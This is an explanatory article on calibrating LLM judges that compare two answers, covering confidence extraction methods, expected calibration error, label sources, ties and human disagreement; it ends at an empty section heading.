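# Calibration of LLM Judges in Pairwise Comparison: Reliability Diagrams and Expected Calibration Error

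## Pairwise LLM judges and what it means for them to be calibrated

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to evaluate text, usually the output of another language model. Developers use LLM judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, work badly on open-ended questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and reported that verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

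That agreement rate is an average, so it doesn't identify which verdicts go against the human preference, and up to a fifth of them do. But a judge can also give a probability with each verdict, ideally a high one where it is dependable and a lower one where it is close to guessing. A judge is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts that a calibrated judge gives at 80% probability are right.

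### Comparing two answers and scoring one

In single-answer grading, the prompt contains one answer, and the LLM judge gives it a score, perhaps from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two answers to the same question, and the judge decides which is better.

Suppose a newspaper article reports that a town council has voted to close the smaller of its two libraries next spring. Summary A reads smoothly but puts the closure in the autumn, while Summary B is clumsy but has the date right. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, Fathullah and Gales (2025) give the judge an article, then two labelled summaries, then the question "Which Summary is more coherent, Summary A or Summary B?" The right choice depends on which quality the question names. In the library example, B should win if the prompt asks which summary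 is more consistent with the article, and A should win if it asks which is more fluent. Human evaluators also rated these qualities separately for *SummEval* (2020), a collection of news articles with machine-written summaries, scoring each summary from 1 to 5 on relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence.

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give either a score. L. L. Thurstone described judgement by pairwise comparison in 1927, and examiners have since used it to assess candidates. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, tested whether comparison is also easier for language models, using the SummEval summaries and rank correlation with human ratings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, had correlations of 0.04 to 0.20 when it scored summaries one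 at a time. With pairwise comparison, most of the models of that size or larger reached 0.30 to 0.50. ChatGPT, a much bigger model, reached 0.38 to 0.45 when scoring summaries one at a time, so scoring may be difficult mainly for small models.

Zheng and colleagues give two further reasons to compare answers in pairs. Separate scores can miss subtle differences between two answers, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

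Comparing pairs takes many more calls to the judge than scoring each text separately. SummEval has 16 summaries per article, which require 16 scores but 240 comparisons if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Fathullah and Gales also worked with a set of 1,056 stories, which would require 1,114,080 comparisons.

Pairwise judgments can also be easier to sway with style than single-answer scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, and asked again. Across four open models, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% under single-answer scoring. In another test, the two answers were designed to follow their instructions equally well. Judges gave them identical scores 85 to 93% of the time when scoring them separately,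 but chose the tie option only 2 to 7% of the time when comparing them.

A winner in a pairwise comparison may have won by very little. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 pairs of answers, and also had them score every answer separately. The average scores of the two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The judges still picked winners, but on average 13.6% of the runs on a pair went against the majority verdict for that pair. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so everyday comparisons are probably steadier. But a verdict looks the same whether the gap is wide or almost nil, so a probability is needed to distinguish the two.

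### Where the verdicts go

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes pairwise comparison by multiple judges as the dominant way to evaluate language models and to train reward models, which score another model's answers during its training.

The most visible use of pairwise judges is ranking models. In one procedure in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo compares each model's answers to 350 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judge sees each pair in both orders, which makes 700 comparisons per model, and the wins, ties and losses become a score from 0 to 10. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) points out that when two models are close, a small systematic error in the judge can put them in the wrong order.

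In training, the verdict serves as a reward, so the model being trained learns to produce more of what the judge prefers, including what it prefers by mistake. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, argue that developers could give uncertain verdicts less weight during training. They also object that current practice treats all verdicts as equally reliable. Users must then either trust every verdict or check them all by hand, which defeats the purpose of having a judge.

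The solution is to send only the doubtful cases to a person or to a stronger, more expensive judge. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this with a chain of models. A cheap model judges each pair first. If its confidence reaches a threshold, its verdict stands; otherwise the pair goes to a better model. If no model in the chain is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

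This use depends most on calibration. Suppose a user wants accepted verdicts to match human preference at least 90% of the time. If the judge's confidence is calibrated, the user can simply set the threshold at 0.9, because verdicts at each confidence level from 0.9 up are right at least 90% of the time. If the judge is overconfident, the same threshold lets through more errors than the user planned for, and the user can't tell from the output.

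### Verdict and confidence

The verdict is the answer the judge chooses in one comparison, and it is usually based on a number. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) models the judge as a function that takes a question and two answers and returns *p*, its estimate of the probability that a human would prefer the first answer. The verdict is the first answer if *p* is at least 0.5 and the second otherwise.

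Confidence is the probability attached to the verdict, whichever answer that happens to be:

*c* = max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

If *p*, the judge's probability that the first answer is better, is 0.9, the verdict is the first answer with confidence 0.9. If *p* is 0.3, the verdict is the second answer with confidence 0.7. There are several ways to get *p* from a model, including reading its internal scores and asking it to state a probability, and they can give different values.

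In a forced two-way choice, a judge's confidence in its verdict runs from 0.5 to 1, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and the verdict goes to the answer with the larger one. At 0.5, the judge has no preference. A judge that writes out its confidence as text can produce a lower figure, such as 30%, but taken literally, that would be a reason to choose the other answer.

The range also depends on having exactly two options. If the judge can also declare a tie, the largest of the three probabilities can be as low as one third. Badshah and colleagues exclude tied comparisons from their data to keep the choice two-way.

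A judge's accuracy can fall below the lowest confidence on the scale. For example, it may be right only 40% of the time on a batch of misleading comparisons. It cannot be calibrated on that batch because it cannot report a confidence that low.

### What calibration requires

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition for any classifier. For a pairwise judge it becomes:

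P(verdict is right | confidence = *c*) = *c*, for every *c* from 0.5 to 1

A judge is calibrated if, among all comparisons where it has confidence *c*, the share of right verdicts is *c*. Out of 100 verdicts with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. "Right" usually means the verdict matches a human preference, though some tests use answers that are objectively correct or incorrect.

The probability in this definition is taken over a population of comparisons. A single wrong verdict at 95% confidence doesn't show that a judge is miscalibrated, because a calibrated judge gets one in twenty such verdicts wrong. A judge that is calibrated on news summaries may be miscalibrated on computer code, which is a different population. Since confidence varies continuously, few comparisons share exactly the same value, so testers have to group comparisons with similar confidence to measure calibration.

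The definition is also weaker than it may seem, because a judge's confidence can be calibrated when *p* is not. Suppose a judge gives the first answer *p* = 0.8 in 100 comparisons and *p* = 0.2 in another 100, so its confidence is 0.8 in all 200. It is right in 70 of the comparisons where it chose the first answer and in 90 of those where it chose the second. That is 160 out of 200, or 80%, which matches its confidence. Yet the first answer won 70% of the time where *p* was 0.8 and 10% of the time where *p* was 0.2. The judge overrated the first answer in both sets, and the errors cancel when the two sets are pooled. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first can produce this pattern. If *p* itself is calibrated, the confidence is too.

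### Accuracy and calibration are separate properties

Two hypothetical judges, X and Y, compare the same 1,000 pairs and give the same verdict on every one. Both are right 750 times, for an accuracy of 75%. Judge X assigns a confidence of 75% to every verdict, and Judge Y assigns 98%.

Judge X's stated confidence of 75% implies 250 errors in 1,000 verdicts, and it makes 250. Judge Y's stated confidence of 98% implies only 20 errors, but it also makes 250. X is calibrated and Y is badly overconfident, even though they are equally accurate. A user who sends every verdict with a confidence below 90% to a human reviewer would have all 1,000 of X's verdicts checked and none of Y's.

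The difference can also affect evaluation results. Suppose both judges favour model M over model N in 600 of the 1,000 comparisons, and are right 75% of the time whichever model they favour. M then has the better answer in 450 of the 600 comparisons it won and 100 of the 400 it lost, or 55% overall. Counting verdicts gives M a win rate of 60% under either judge. Averaging the probabilities for M gives the correct 55% under Judge X but 59.6% under Judge Y, whose probabilities are so close to certainty that averaging them barely improves on the raw count.

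Judge Y is overconfident because its confidence exceeds the frequency with which it is right. A judge that gave the same verdicts with 60% confidence would be underconfident, because it would be right more than 60% of the time. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in the same way and warns that errors in either direction add noise to later steps such as training a reward model. In a system that routes cases by confidence, overconfidence lets wrong verdicts through unchecked, while underconfidence wastes reviewers' time on verdicts that could have been accepted without review.

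A judge can be underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others. It might be right 70% of the time when its confidence is 60%, and 80% of the time when its confidence is 90%. If it makes equally many judgments at each level, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so comparing the two averages would not reveal either error. Calibration therefore has to hold at each level of confidence.

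### Where the test comes from

Meteorologists were asking whether their forecasts were calibrated before computers made forecasts. *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) reports that some weather forecasts included probabilities or odds before 1800, though historians of the field used to begin with a 1906 article by W. E. Cooke. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) grouped rain forecasts by their stated probability and compared that probability with how often it had rained. Guo and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for modern neural networks in 2017, and by 2024 Jung and colleagues were applying it to LLM judges choosing between two answers.

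## How a confidence figure is taken from a judge

Testers commonly get a confidence figure from an LLM judge in one of four ways. They can read the probability the judge assigns to its verdict, ask the judge to state a figure, run the judge several times and count how often it gives each verdict, or train a small second model to predict from the judge's internal state whether the verdict is right. These methods need different levels of access to the model, and their costs vary by a factor of ten or more.

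### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before writing each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

In a pairwise comparison, the tokens of interest are the labels of the two answers, usually "A" and "B". If their logits are *a* and *b*, the tester applies the softmax to those two alone:

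*p* = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B. Then *p* = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82, so the verdict is A with confidence 0.82. Only the gap between the logits matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result. Confidence approaches 1 quickly as the gap widens, reaching 0.95 at a gap of 3 and 0.99 at a gap of 5.

The tester has to read the logits at the point where the judge is about to write the label. Fathullah and Gales arrange this by writing the beginning of the judge's answer themselves. Flan-T5 has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They give the encoder the article, the two labelled summaries and the question, and start the decoder's output with the word "Summary", so the natural next token is "A" or "B".

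Qwen2.5-Instruct is a decoder-only model that continues a single chat-formatted sequence containing both the prompt and the reply. For the set of 1,056 stories, the system message describes the model as an expert story assessor. The user message contains Story A and Story B, the question "Which story is better overall, Story A or B?" and an instruction to answer only with one of those labels. The reply is prefilled with "Story", and Fathullah and Gales read the logits for "A" and "B" at the next position.

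This method takes the least compute of the four because it needs only one pass through the model and no generated text. But it requires logits or the probabilities computed from them. Anyone running an open-weight model has both. A commercial service may return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) mentions one with a limit of 20. If the losing label isn't among them, its probability is missing. Other services may return only text. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models as judges, but their table of token-probability results includes only eight and omits Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini, among others.

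### What the two-token softmax discards

Applying the softmax to only two tokens discards the probability of everything else the judge might have written. Suppose the full vocabulary gives "A" a probability of 81% and "B" 18%, leaving 1% for all other tokens. The two-token softmax gives A a confidence of 0.82. Now suppose "A" has 1.8% and "B" 0.4%, because most of the probability is on "Both" or the start of an explanation. The confidence is again 0.82, although the judge was very unlikely to write either label. The two original probabilities sum to 99% in the first case and 2.2% in the second, so their sum is worth recording alongside the confidence.

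Fathullah and Gales start the reply for the judge, which keeps that sum high. Badshah and colleagues' procedure may be less reliable. Their prompt asks for the verdict in double square brackets, but they read the logits for "A" and "B" at the first token of the response. A judge that followed the format would begin with a bracket, so they might be comparing two tokens that are both unlikely at that position.

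A verdict can also correspond to more than one token. Many vocabularies have separate entries for "A", "a" and "A" with a space before it. *Auditing the Judge*, which studies judges that answer yes or no, therefore adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express each verdict before dividing:

*p*(yes) = (sum over "yes" tokens) / (sum over "yes" tokens + sum over "no" tokens)

The same formula works for A and B. It still leaves out any probability on a tie or a refusal.

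### Token probabilities after written reasoning

Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. The probabilities of the verdict labels then tend towards 0 or 1, because the model predicts each token from all the text before it. Once the judge has written "Summary B gets the date right, so it is the better summary", the label "B" is almost certain to follow. Its probability reflects how clearly the label follows from the written conclusion, so it can be high even when the conclusion is wrong.

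Suppose a judge's reasoning favours answer A in 70% of runs and B in the other 30%, and the label matches the reasoning 99% of the time. In a single run, the label's token probability will be 0.99 for one answer or the other, even though the judge chooses A in only about 70% of runs. The token probability is measured after the judge has written its reasoning, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which answer the reasoning would favour.

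*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges that could choose among four verdicts, one of them "conflicting". The researchers looked at the probabilities at the verdict token to see whether a judge had come close to choosing "conflicting" before it settled on another verdict. But the required output format put a reasoning field before the verdict field. They concluded that the verdict token only repeats a choice the judge has already made in its reasoning. An earlier attempt, which restricted the judge to a single letter, had failed partly because the letter wasn't always the first token.

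Models that answer questions have the same problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the final-answer probabilities of reasoning models can be "heavily saturated" after a long chain of reasoning. On two sets of questions, the researchers stopped the chain at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer as a single token and read the probabilities there. They report that the model had already committed to an answer by that point, so reading the probabilities earlier may reduce the saturation without removing it.

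A simpler solution is to leave out the reasoning. Badshah and colleagues removed the request for an explanation from a standard judging prompt to read the verdict token directly. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes the judge less accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that removing written reasoning often spread out judges' probabilities over possible scores and often improved their performance.

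### Verbalised confidence

A tester can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model that returns text, and it adds only a few tokens to the output. The program that reads the reply then has to extract the number and convert it to a scale from 0 to 1.

The wording of the request determines what the number means. Tian and colleagues ask the judge for the better output, then a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, then an explanation. Radharapu and colleagues ask for reasoning, then a verdict, then a score from 0 to 100 for "how likely your answer is to be correct", which is the quantity that a calibration test checks.

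Badshah and colleagues ask the judge for a confidence score from 0.0 (a total guess) to 1.0 (absolute certainty). But a total guess between two options is right half the time, so a judge that followed the instruction literally would report 0.0 where the calibrated figure is 0.5. Since they use the score directly as the confidence, some of the calibration error they measure could come from the scale.

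A prompt can also be inconsistent about its scale. One of Radharapu and colleagues' prompts asks for a score from 0 to 100 but gives "Confidence: 0.85" as an example. If a judge replies "0.9", the program needs a rule for whether to read that as 90% or 0.9%.

It also matters whether the judge gives the number before or after its reasoning. According to *CALIBER* (2026), which is about models that solve problems, a number given beforehand estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, while one given afterwards estimates how likely its particular answer is to be right. For a judge, the number given afterwards is the one that applies to its verdict.

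Radharapu and colleagues tested the effect of prompt wording by telling the judge, in one version of the prompt, to express any uncertainty in its reasoning. They measured calibration with the Kuiper statistic, which adds up the gaps between confidence and correctness without using bins. Lower values are better. With scores from 0 to 100, the instruction lowered the statistic from 0.203 to 0.143 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and from 0.178 to 0.145 for the 70-billion-parameter version. For a version of the smaller model fine-tuned as a judge, however, it rose slightly, from 0.171 to 0.185. Measured calibration error therefore depends on both the judge and the prompt. Verbalised confidence figures can also look fairly well calibrated on average while failing to separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

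### Token probabilities and stated probabilities on 490 pairs

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. The judge in the paper's pairwise experiments was OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 7, 2025 version). For the stated probabilities, Landesberg asked the judge how likely it was that Response A was better than Response B, and told it to reply with a number between 0 and 1 and no explanation, which gives *p* directly. For the token probabilities, Landesberg used the probabilities of "A" and "B" when the judge chose between the answers.

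Landesberg then sorted the comparisons into five bins by the probability given to A, and compared the average probability in each bin with how often A was the better answer according to the reference labels.

| Probability given to A | Elicited: average | Elicited: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
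| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap was 0.12 for elicited probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Where the token probability for A was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A was the better answer only 61% of the time. The elicited probabilities in the same range averaged 0.88, and A was better 76% of the time.

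Landesberg's averages give the five bins equal weight, whereas expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin by its number of comparisons. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting the bins this way would probably raise the average for token probabilities from 0.27. Landesberg doesn't give the number of comparisons in each bin, so readers can't calculate the weighted figure.

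The middle bins are also erratic. With token probabilities, A was better 57% of the time in the 0.2–0.4 bin but only 36% of the time in the 0.6–0.8 bin, when it should have been better more often in the higher bin. Few token probabilities fall in the middle of the range, so these percentages may come from only a handful of pairs.

Landesberg's explanation is that token probabilities reflect the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer format, while asking for a probability forces it to deliberate about its uncertainty. The experiment doesn't test this. The prompt for the elicited probability asked for a number without an explanation, so any deliberation would not appear in the output. Elicited probabilities clearly did better for this judge on these pairs, but another model could behave differently.

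### Agreement between runs

A tester can also run the judge several times on the same pair and use the share of runs that give the most common verdict as the confidence. If eight runs out of ten choose A, the verdict is A with confidence 0.8. Like verbalised confidence, this method needs only the judge's text, and it also works when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. Each run can follow a different line of reasoning, so the share captures uncertainty that a token probability misses when it is read after a single chain of reasoning.

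The runs have to be able to differ, which depends on the temperature. The model divides its logits by the temperature, applies the softmax, and samples a token from the resulting probabilities. At a temperature of 0, it always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs should agree however close the choice was. Tian and colleagues use ten runs at a temperature of 0.7. Radharapu and colleagues tried 5 to 30 runs and temperatures from 0 to 1.5. They found that calibration was worst at a temperature of 0 and, for most models, best with the same combination of ten runs at 0.7.

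With few runs, confidence can take only a few values. With five runs and two possible verdicts, the majority has three, four or five votes, so confidence can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. Ten runs allow six values, from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1.

The figure is also subject to chance. The judge with logits of 2.0 and 0.5 had a token probability of 0.82 for A. At a temperature of 0.7, the gap between the logits grows from 1.5 to 2.14, and the probability of drawing A rises to about 0.90. All five runs then choose A about 57% of the time, and the tester would record a confidence of 1.0.

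Jung and colleagues vary the prompt between runs, a method they call simulated annotators. In the version that Badshah and colleagues tested, the prompt for each of five runs begins with a different set of five example comparisons and their verdicts, drawn from a pool of 50. The sets represent the different backgrounds of five human annotators. The confidence is the share of runs that agree with the majority verdict. The method requires some labelled examples as well as repeated runs.

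The coarse scale matters when a system accepts only verdicts above a confidence threshold. If the possible values are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, a threshold of 0.9 requires all five runs to agree. Badshah and colleagues used simulated annotators with Jung and colleagues' acceptance rule on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons that includes human preferences, allowing an error rate of 10%. In effect, the system could accept only unanimous verdicts, which made up 17 to 23% of comparisons depending on the judge. Their own method, which uses a continuous confidence, accepted 25 to 54%, although its statistical rule was also less conservative.

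Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and a judge that reasons first has to write out its reasoning every time. Because of the cost, Badshah and colleagues used simulated annotators with only their two smallest judges when comparing confidence measures. Agreement between runs also measures how repeatable a verdict is, not whether it is correct. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will give the same verdict in every run, even when the shorter answer is better.

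### A linear probe on the judge's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Without changing the judge, Radharapu and colleagues train a linear probe to predict from its activations whether its verdict is right. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Totals below 0 become 0 and totals above 1 become 1, so the output can serve as a confidence.

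To train the probe, Radharapu and colleagues ran the judge on comparisons whose correct verdicts they knew. The judge wrote its reasoning, including any doubts, and gave a verdict. They recorded the activations at the last token and labelled each comparison 1 if the judge's verdict was right and 0 if wrong. The training set had 4,000 comparisons, half with objectively correct answers and half with human preferences. Activations from the middle layers worked best.

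Training adjusts the weights to minimise the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probe's output *ŷ* and the label *y*:

loss = (1/*N*) × Σ(*ŷ* − *y*)²

This loss rewards calibrated probabilities. Suppose the judge is right in 70% of a group of comparisons that the probe can't tell apart. If the probe outputs 0.7 for all of them, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. An output of 1.0 would give 0.30, and an output of 0.5 would give 0.25. In general, if the judge is right in a share *q* of such comparisons, an output of *q* gives the lowest average loss.

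Like a verbalised figure, the probe's output can fall below 0.5, which favours the other answer. The probe can give such a figure because it has learned from labelled examples of the judge's past mistakes, which the other methods don't normally use. This labelled data therefore partly explains why the probe was well calibrated in Radharapu and colleagues' tests, where it beat verbalised confidence and repeated runs on most datasets.

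A probe needs only one run of the judge per comparison, so it takes about a tenth of the computation needed for ten samples. But the tester needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial services, and a training set of comparisons whose correct verdicts are known. If the developer retrains the judge, its activations may change, and the probe may need retraining too.

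## What counts as the judge being right

To check a judge's calibration, a tester needs a correct verdict for every pair. The verdict is clear if only one answer contains an arithmetic mistake. If the answers differ mainly in length or tone, the usual standard is what people prefer, and people often disagree. The same confidence figures can look perfectly calibrated or badly underconfident, depending on how the tester handles that disagreement.

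### Where the labels come from

A label records which answer in a pair is better. SummEval has no such labels, because people scored its summaries one at a time. To test a pairwise judge on it, a tester can average the human scores for each summary and label the summary with the higher average as the better of the pair. SummEval has 100 articles with 240 ordered comparisons each, which gives 24,000 comparisons for each of the four qualities scored. Fathullah and Gales measure calibration on SummEval but don't state their rule for turning scores into labels. For their set of 1,056 stories, they average the human scores on six qualities into one overall score, so a story can score higher than another on four of the six qualities and still have the lower overall score.

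MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena record preferences between two answers directly. MT-Bench tests how well chatbots follow instructions over several turns of conversation. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two models their own questions and vote for the better answer, so each label is normally one person's opinion.

RewardBench is a collection of pairs from many sources for testing reward models, and each pair has a designated winner. Radharapu and colleagues use about 3,000 of its pairs, mostly about chat and human preference, with some on safety, coding and reasoning.

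In each JudgeBench pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. A judge that chooses the better-written answer is therefore wrong if that answer has the mistake. The questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Tian and colleagues use 350 of these pairs.

The type of label can change which confidence method looks best. Radharapu and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,700 pairs labelled by correctness and 10,200 labelled by human preference. Verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than the majority share of repeated runs on the correctness pairs (0.108 against 0.137), but a much higher one on the preference pairs (0.194 against 0.065). The questions also differed between the two sets, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal.

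### Ties and near-ties

People sometimes consider two answers equally good, but a two-way judge has to choose one. Badshah and colleagues follow Jung and colleagues in removing these ties, then sample 2,000 of the remaining comparisons. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) excludes ties from ECE but keeps them as a third category when calculating agreement with the labels, so its calibration and agreement figures describe different sets of comparisons. JudgeBench avoids ties because one answer is always correct.

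One of the judges Radharapu and colleagues tested can declare a tie. They count a verdict as right if it ranks the winning answer higher, so a verdict of "tie" presumably counts as an error.

Removing ties usually makes a judge look better. Suppose people have a preference in 800 of 1,000 comparisons and call the other 200 ties. In the 800, the judge has a confidence of 85% and is right 80% of the time. In the 200 ties, it has a confidence of 70%. Without the ties, its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is 5 points. If the tester keeps the ties and labels each one by the toss of a coin, the judge is right in about half of them. Its accuracy falls to 74%, and its ECE rises to 8 points:

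0.8 × |80 − 85| + 0.2 × |50 − 70| = 4 + 4 = 8

Dropping ties can also hide good calibration. A judge that reports 50% confidence on every tie would be perfectly calibrated on them, but its score won't reflect this if the tester has removed the ties.

Badshah and colleagues' method limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, but the guarantee holds only if new comparisons come from the same population as the labelled ones. Their labelled comparisons contain no ties, so the guarantee doesn't extend to new comparisons that include ties. In everyday use, nobody knows in advance which pairs people would call ties.

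Near-ties usually stay in the data, even though their labels could easily have gone the other way. Suppose three people give one summary scores of 4, 4 and 5 and another 4, 4 and 4. The first wins, 4.33 to 4.00 on average, because one person gave it one more point. A tester could require a larger gap, but that would again remove difficult comparisons. Dataset creators sometimes remove them before anyone tests a judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) that the original release of HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated answer pairs, left out examples with high disagreement.

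### Matching the majority or matching the share

Suppose a tester has 1,000 pairs, and in each one 70% of people prefer answer A. The judge gives A a probability of 0.70 every time, so its verdict is always A with confidence 0.70.

If the label is the majority preference, the judge is right in all 1,000 comparisons. Its accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 70%, so it looks underconfident by 30 percentage points. If the label is instead the preference of one randomly chosen person per pair, the judge is right in about 700 comparisons and is perfectly calibrated.

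A judge's confidence could therefore estimate either of two quantities:

- the probability that its verdict matches the majority preference
- the share of people who agree with its verdict

Li and colleagues define the second as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer a given answer.

Most benchmarks fall between one vote and the whole population, because they take the majority of a small panel. If 70% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen people will have a majority for A with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. The judge's apparent error depends on the size of the panel:

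| People per pair | Majority prefers A | Judge at 0.70 looks underconfident by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0 points |
| 3 | 78% | 8 points |
| 5 | 84% | 14 points |
| 9 | 90% | 20 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 30 points |

A judge doesn't normally know what share of people prefer an answer. Suppose the evidence gives an 80% chance that 60% of people prefer A and a 20% chance that only 40% do. The probability that A is the majority choice is 0.80, while the expected share of people who prefer A is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Both are reasonable confidence figures for the same verdict, but a user who accepts only verdicts with confidence above 0.75 would accept this one at 0.80 and reject it at 0.56.

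The difference disappears when one answer is objectively correct, because there is no split of opinion to estimate. Confidence can then only mean the probability that the judge chose the correct answer.

### How often people disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked at the individual annotations behind two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and their version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

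Most of these disagreements have causes other than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of diverging pairs by hand and found that differences in length played a part in 38% of them in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear requests contributed to about a fifth of the sampled pairs in each dataset, and factual errors and other defects contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. More votes would help settle which answer has an error but wouldn't make people agree about how long an answer should be.

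Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models preferred one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. LLM judges also kept picking a winner when annotators disagreed.

### The case against majority labels

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that testers shouldn't measure calibration against the majority when people legitimately disagree. They imagine an oracle, a classifier whose probabilities for each item are the exact shares of people who voted for each option. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, and ECE counts the difference as error. To reach an ECE of zero, the oracle would have to misreport how people voted.

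They demonstrated this on ChaosNLI, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item has 100 votes. On a subset of about 1,500 items, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had an ECE of 0.14, although its top choice matched the majority only 74% of the time. The gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary data, because the dataset's creators chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

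Baan and colleagues propose comparing probabilities with vote shares item by item. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance, which for a two-way choice is the absolute difference between the judge's probability for A and the share of people who prefer A. A judge that gives 0.70 where 70% prefer A has a distance of zero. The measure requires no bins, and researchers can use it to identify individual bad estimates.

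They also applied temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one fitted number, to RoBERTa. Its ECE against the majority vote fell from 0.14 to 0.03. But its average distance from the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, so its probabilities reflected disagreement among people only slightly better than before.

Item-by-item comparison needs many votes on each pair. If 70% of people prefer A, the observed share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with ten votes and about 5 with 100. A benchmark with one vote per pair can't usefully estimate the share for any single pair.

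### Replies to the objection

The oracle scores poorly because each label is the majority vote, but ECE can also be computed with other labels. If each item's label is one randomly chosen person's vote, the oracle is calibrated. More generally, Li and colleagues point out that if a pairwise judge's probability equals the preference share on every pair, then A gets 70% of the votes among the pairs where the judge gives A a probability of 0.70.

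Calibration against single votes is a weaker test than Baan and colleagues' distance, because a judge can pass it without matching the true share of people who prefer A on each pair. Suppose 90% of people prefer A in half of the pairs and 50% prefer A in the other half. A judge that always gives A a probability of 0.70 is calibrated against single votes, because A receives 70% of them overall. But its probability is 20 percentage points away from the true share on every pair.

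Majority labels are appropriate when a developer wants to know which answer most people would choose, however narrow the majority. For that purpose, a judge with a confidence of 0.70 in verdicts that always match the majority is underconfident. Majority labels also make sense when the instructions fix a single standard, such as factual accuracy, and annotators disagree because some misapplied it.

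Two years later, the same four researchers took a less absolute position in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024). They accept that users need to know both how likely a model is to be wrong and how much people disagree, but they object to using one probability for both. A judge's probability of 0.50 could mean that people are evenly split or that the judge can't predict what they think. They recommend using the model's probabilities to represent human disagreement and a separate component to predict the model's errors.

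### Judging when raters legitimately differ

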